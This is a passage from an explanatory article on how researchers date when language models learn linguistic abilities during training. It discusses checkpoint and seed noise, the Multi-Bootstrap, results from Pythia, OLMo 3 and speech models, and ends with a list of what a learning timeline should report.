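| 21 billion | +3.0 |
| 42 billion | +3.1 |
| 63 billion | −2.2 |
| 84 billion | −0.7 |
| 100 billion | −15.5 |

The warm-up appears to help with grammar at 42 billion tokens, but to do serious harm by the end of training.

Some of this variation may not be random. The learning rate stayed constant until the last tenth of training and then fell, so the final checkpoint differs systematically from the earlier ones. The comparisons involve two runs, which makes them noisier than a single model's score.

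Most of the variation came from a few kinds of sentence. The effect's standard deviation across checkpoints averaged 5.7 points for BLiMP's semantic sets, which test quantifiers and words such as "any" and "ever", compared with 1.5 points for word forms and 0.9 for syntax. Timelines for agreement should therefore be more reliable than those for quantifiers.

Noise particularly affects relative thresholds because they depend on the highest score in the run. Suppose the true score on the fact test levels off at 30%, but one checkpoint scores 31% by chance. The 97% threshold is then 30.07%, which is above the true plateau, so a checkpoint can reach it only by chance. Averaging neighbouring checkpoints or requiring the score to stay above the threshold for several checkpoints reduces this problem but makes the date less precise.

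### Noise between seeds

A single run also cannot show how much a timeline depends on the random seed. To address this, Sellam and colleagues trained the MultiBERTs, 25 BERT-base models that differ in their starting parameters and data order, and released 28 intermediate checkpoints for each of five models. Google's original BERT scored within the range of the 25 models on most fine-tuning tasks, but it beat all of them on QQP, a question-matching task, and did worse than all of them on SQuAD. Its training settings were not identical to theirs, so the seed may not explain these differences, but they show the risk of treating one published model as typical.

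Sellam and colleagues also proposed a way to measure the uncertainty, the Multi-Bootstrap. It works as follows for an average score:

1. Draw as many seeds as there are models, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Draw a new set of test items in the same way.
3. Calculate the average score of the drawn models on the drawn items.
4. Repeat many times and use the spread of the results as the uncertainty.

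Sampling both seeds and test items matters because adding seeds cannot make up for a small test. With 25 models, SuperGLUE's pronoun task would still have only 104 development items. When researchers compare two versions of a model that share a seed, the method keeps each pair together, so differences between seeds partly cancel out.

The method could be extended to timelines by recalculating the threshold date in every repetition, using the same drawn items for all checkpoints. This would give a range of dates instead of a single one. The range would be approximate, because the proof behind the Multi-Bootstrap covers averages, not dates that can jump from one checkpoint to the next. With only five seeds, it would probably also be too narrow.

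PolyPythias extends this approach to left-to-right models, with ten seeds for each of five sizes. The average curves were very similar across seeds and sizes, and F1 scores from models of different sizes had an average correlation of 0.99. That correlation combines all tasks and checkpoints, so it doesn't directly test whether models of different sizes learn the tasks in the same order. It could be high just because scores rise during training and some tasks are easier than others.

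Models with similar average scores can still disagree on individual questions. Van der Wal and colleagues used Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement) to compare multiple-choice answers between models trained from different random seeds. Agreement peaked at about 0.7 near update 1,000, then fell to about 0.5 by update 10,000 and stayed there. The team suspects that the early peak occurred because the models were all choosing the same wrong answers before they learned to do better.

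Two of the 50 runs were outliers, with sudden jumps in loss and drops in accuracy. Both were of models with 410 million parameters, so a researcher who trained one model of that size would have had a one-in-five chance of getting an abnormal run. Statistics of the parameters, such as their magnitude and variance, began to deviate long before accuracy fell. However, predicting final performance reliably took at least 120,000 of the 143,000 updates, too late to save much computation.

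### Word forms and meaning in Pythia and OLMo 3

An apparent order can also come from comparing two different kinds of measurement. Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition*, concluded that models learn word forms before meanings. They tested word forms by comparing the probabilities of two continuations, such as "books." and "book." after "I love". Without the full stop, "book" could begin an acceptable phrase like "book clubs".

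In Pythia, the preference for the right form began before 100 million tokens of training and levelled off between 1 and 10 billion. By then, the model gave the right form about 30 to 35 times the probability of the wrong one. In OLMo 3, the preference levelled off between 10 and 100 billion tokens, but no public checkpoints are early enough to show when it began.

To track meaning, the team measured the cosine similarity between a word's vector at each checkpoint and its vector at the final checkpoint. In Pythia, this similarity began to rise well after 1 billion tokens and levelled off after 100 billion. In OLMo 3, it levelled off at about 2 trillion tokens.

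This measure shows when the vectors stop moving, not when the model learns what words mean. It must reach its maximum at the last checkpoint, where each vector is compared with itself. Both plateaus also come about a third of the way through training, at 100 billion tokens for Pythia and 2 trillion for OLMo 3, as one would expect if their timing depended mainly on the length of the run or its learning-rate schedule.

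A better comparison would test both abilities with word probabilities. For instance, a researcher could compare "books" with "book" to test word form, and "books" with a plural noun that does not fit the context to test meaning. Shirin Abkenar and colleagues have good evidence that Pythia learns common word forms early, but much weaker evidence that it learns meaning later.

### Models trained on speech

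Text models learn part of speech early, but most of the speech models in *Tracking the emergence of linguistic structure in self-supervised models learning from speech* learned it among the last of the nine kinds of structure tested, which ranged from acoustics to grammatical dependencies. The six models trained on 831 hours of spoken Dutch, with two seeds for each of three training objectives. A structure counted as learned when its score reached 95% of its maximum.

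Two of the training objectives led to a similar order. Wav2Vec2 models learn to pick the correct representation of a hidden stretch of sound from several alternatives, while first-round HuBERT models predict labels based on acoustic features. Both learned acoustics first, then speech sounds, syllables and words, and finally part of speech and sentence structure.

A text model receives input already divided into words or word pieces, whereas a speech model has to find such units in continuous sound. That could explain why part of speech comes so much later in speech models. The study does not establish that these models need words before they can learn syntax, but it suggests testing this by suppressing word forms during training.

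Second-round HuBERT models learned the different structures more in parallel than first-round models did. Both have the same architecture and predict labels, but the second-round labels come from a first-round model's internal representations, which have already moved partway from acoustics towards linguistic units. Changing the prediction target therefore changed the timing, while the two seeds for each objective gave consistent results. RoBERTa always predicts words or word pieces, so its timeline cannot show how much the order depends on the prediction target.

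The speech dates have some of the same problems as the RoBERTa ones. The nine measures use different scales and start from different baselines, so 95% of the best score does not represent the same amount of learning on each. The dates also depend on the length of the run. When the team continued training some of the models from 100,000 to 200,000 updates, only the score for grammatical dependencies consistently improved. A longer run would therefore make its date later but hardly change most of the others.

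### What a timeline should report

Readers can judge a learning timeline, and compare it with others, if it includes:

- the raw scores, along with the scores for guessing and for an untrained model
- the exact threshold, and the dates under at least one alternative, such as a share of the gain over the starting score
- the batch size, sequence length and learning-rate schedule, so that readers can convert updates into tokens
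- the first checkpoint and the spacing between checkpoints, with "before the first checkpoint" as a possible date
- the number of seeds and test items, and a range of dates that reflects both
- any smoothing, and whether a score has to stay above the threshold or only reach it once
- a continuous score as well as accuracy
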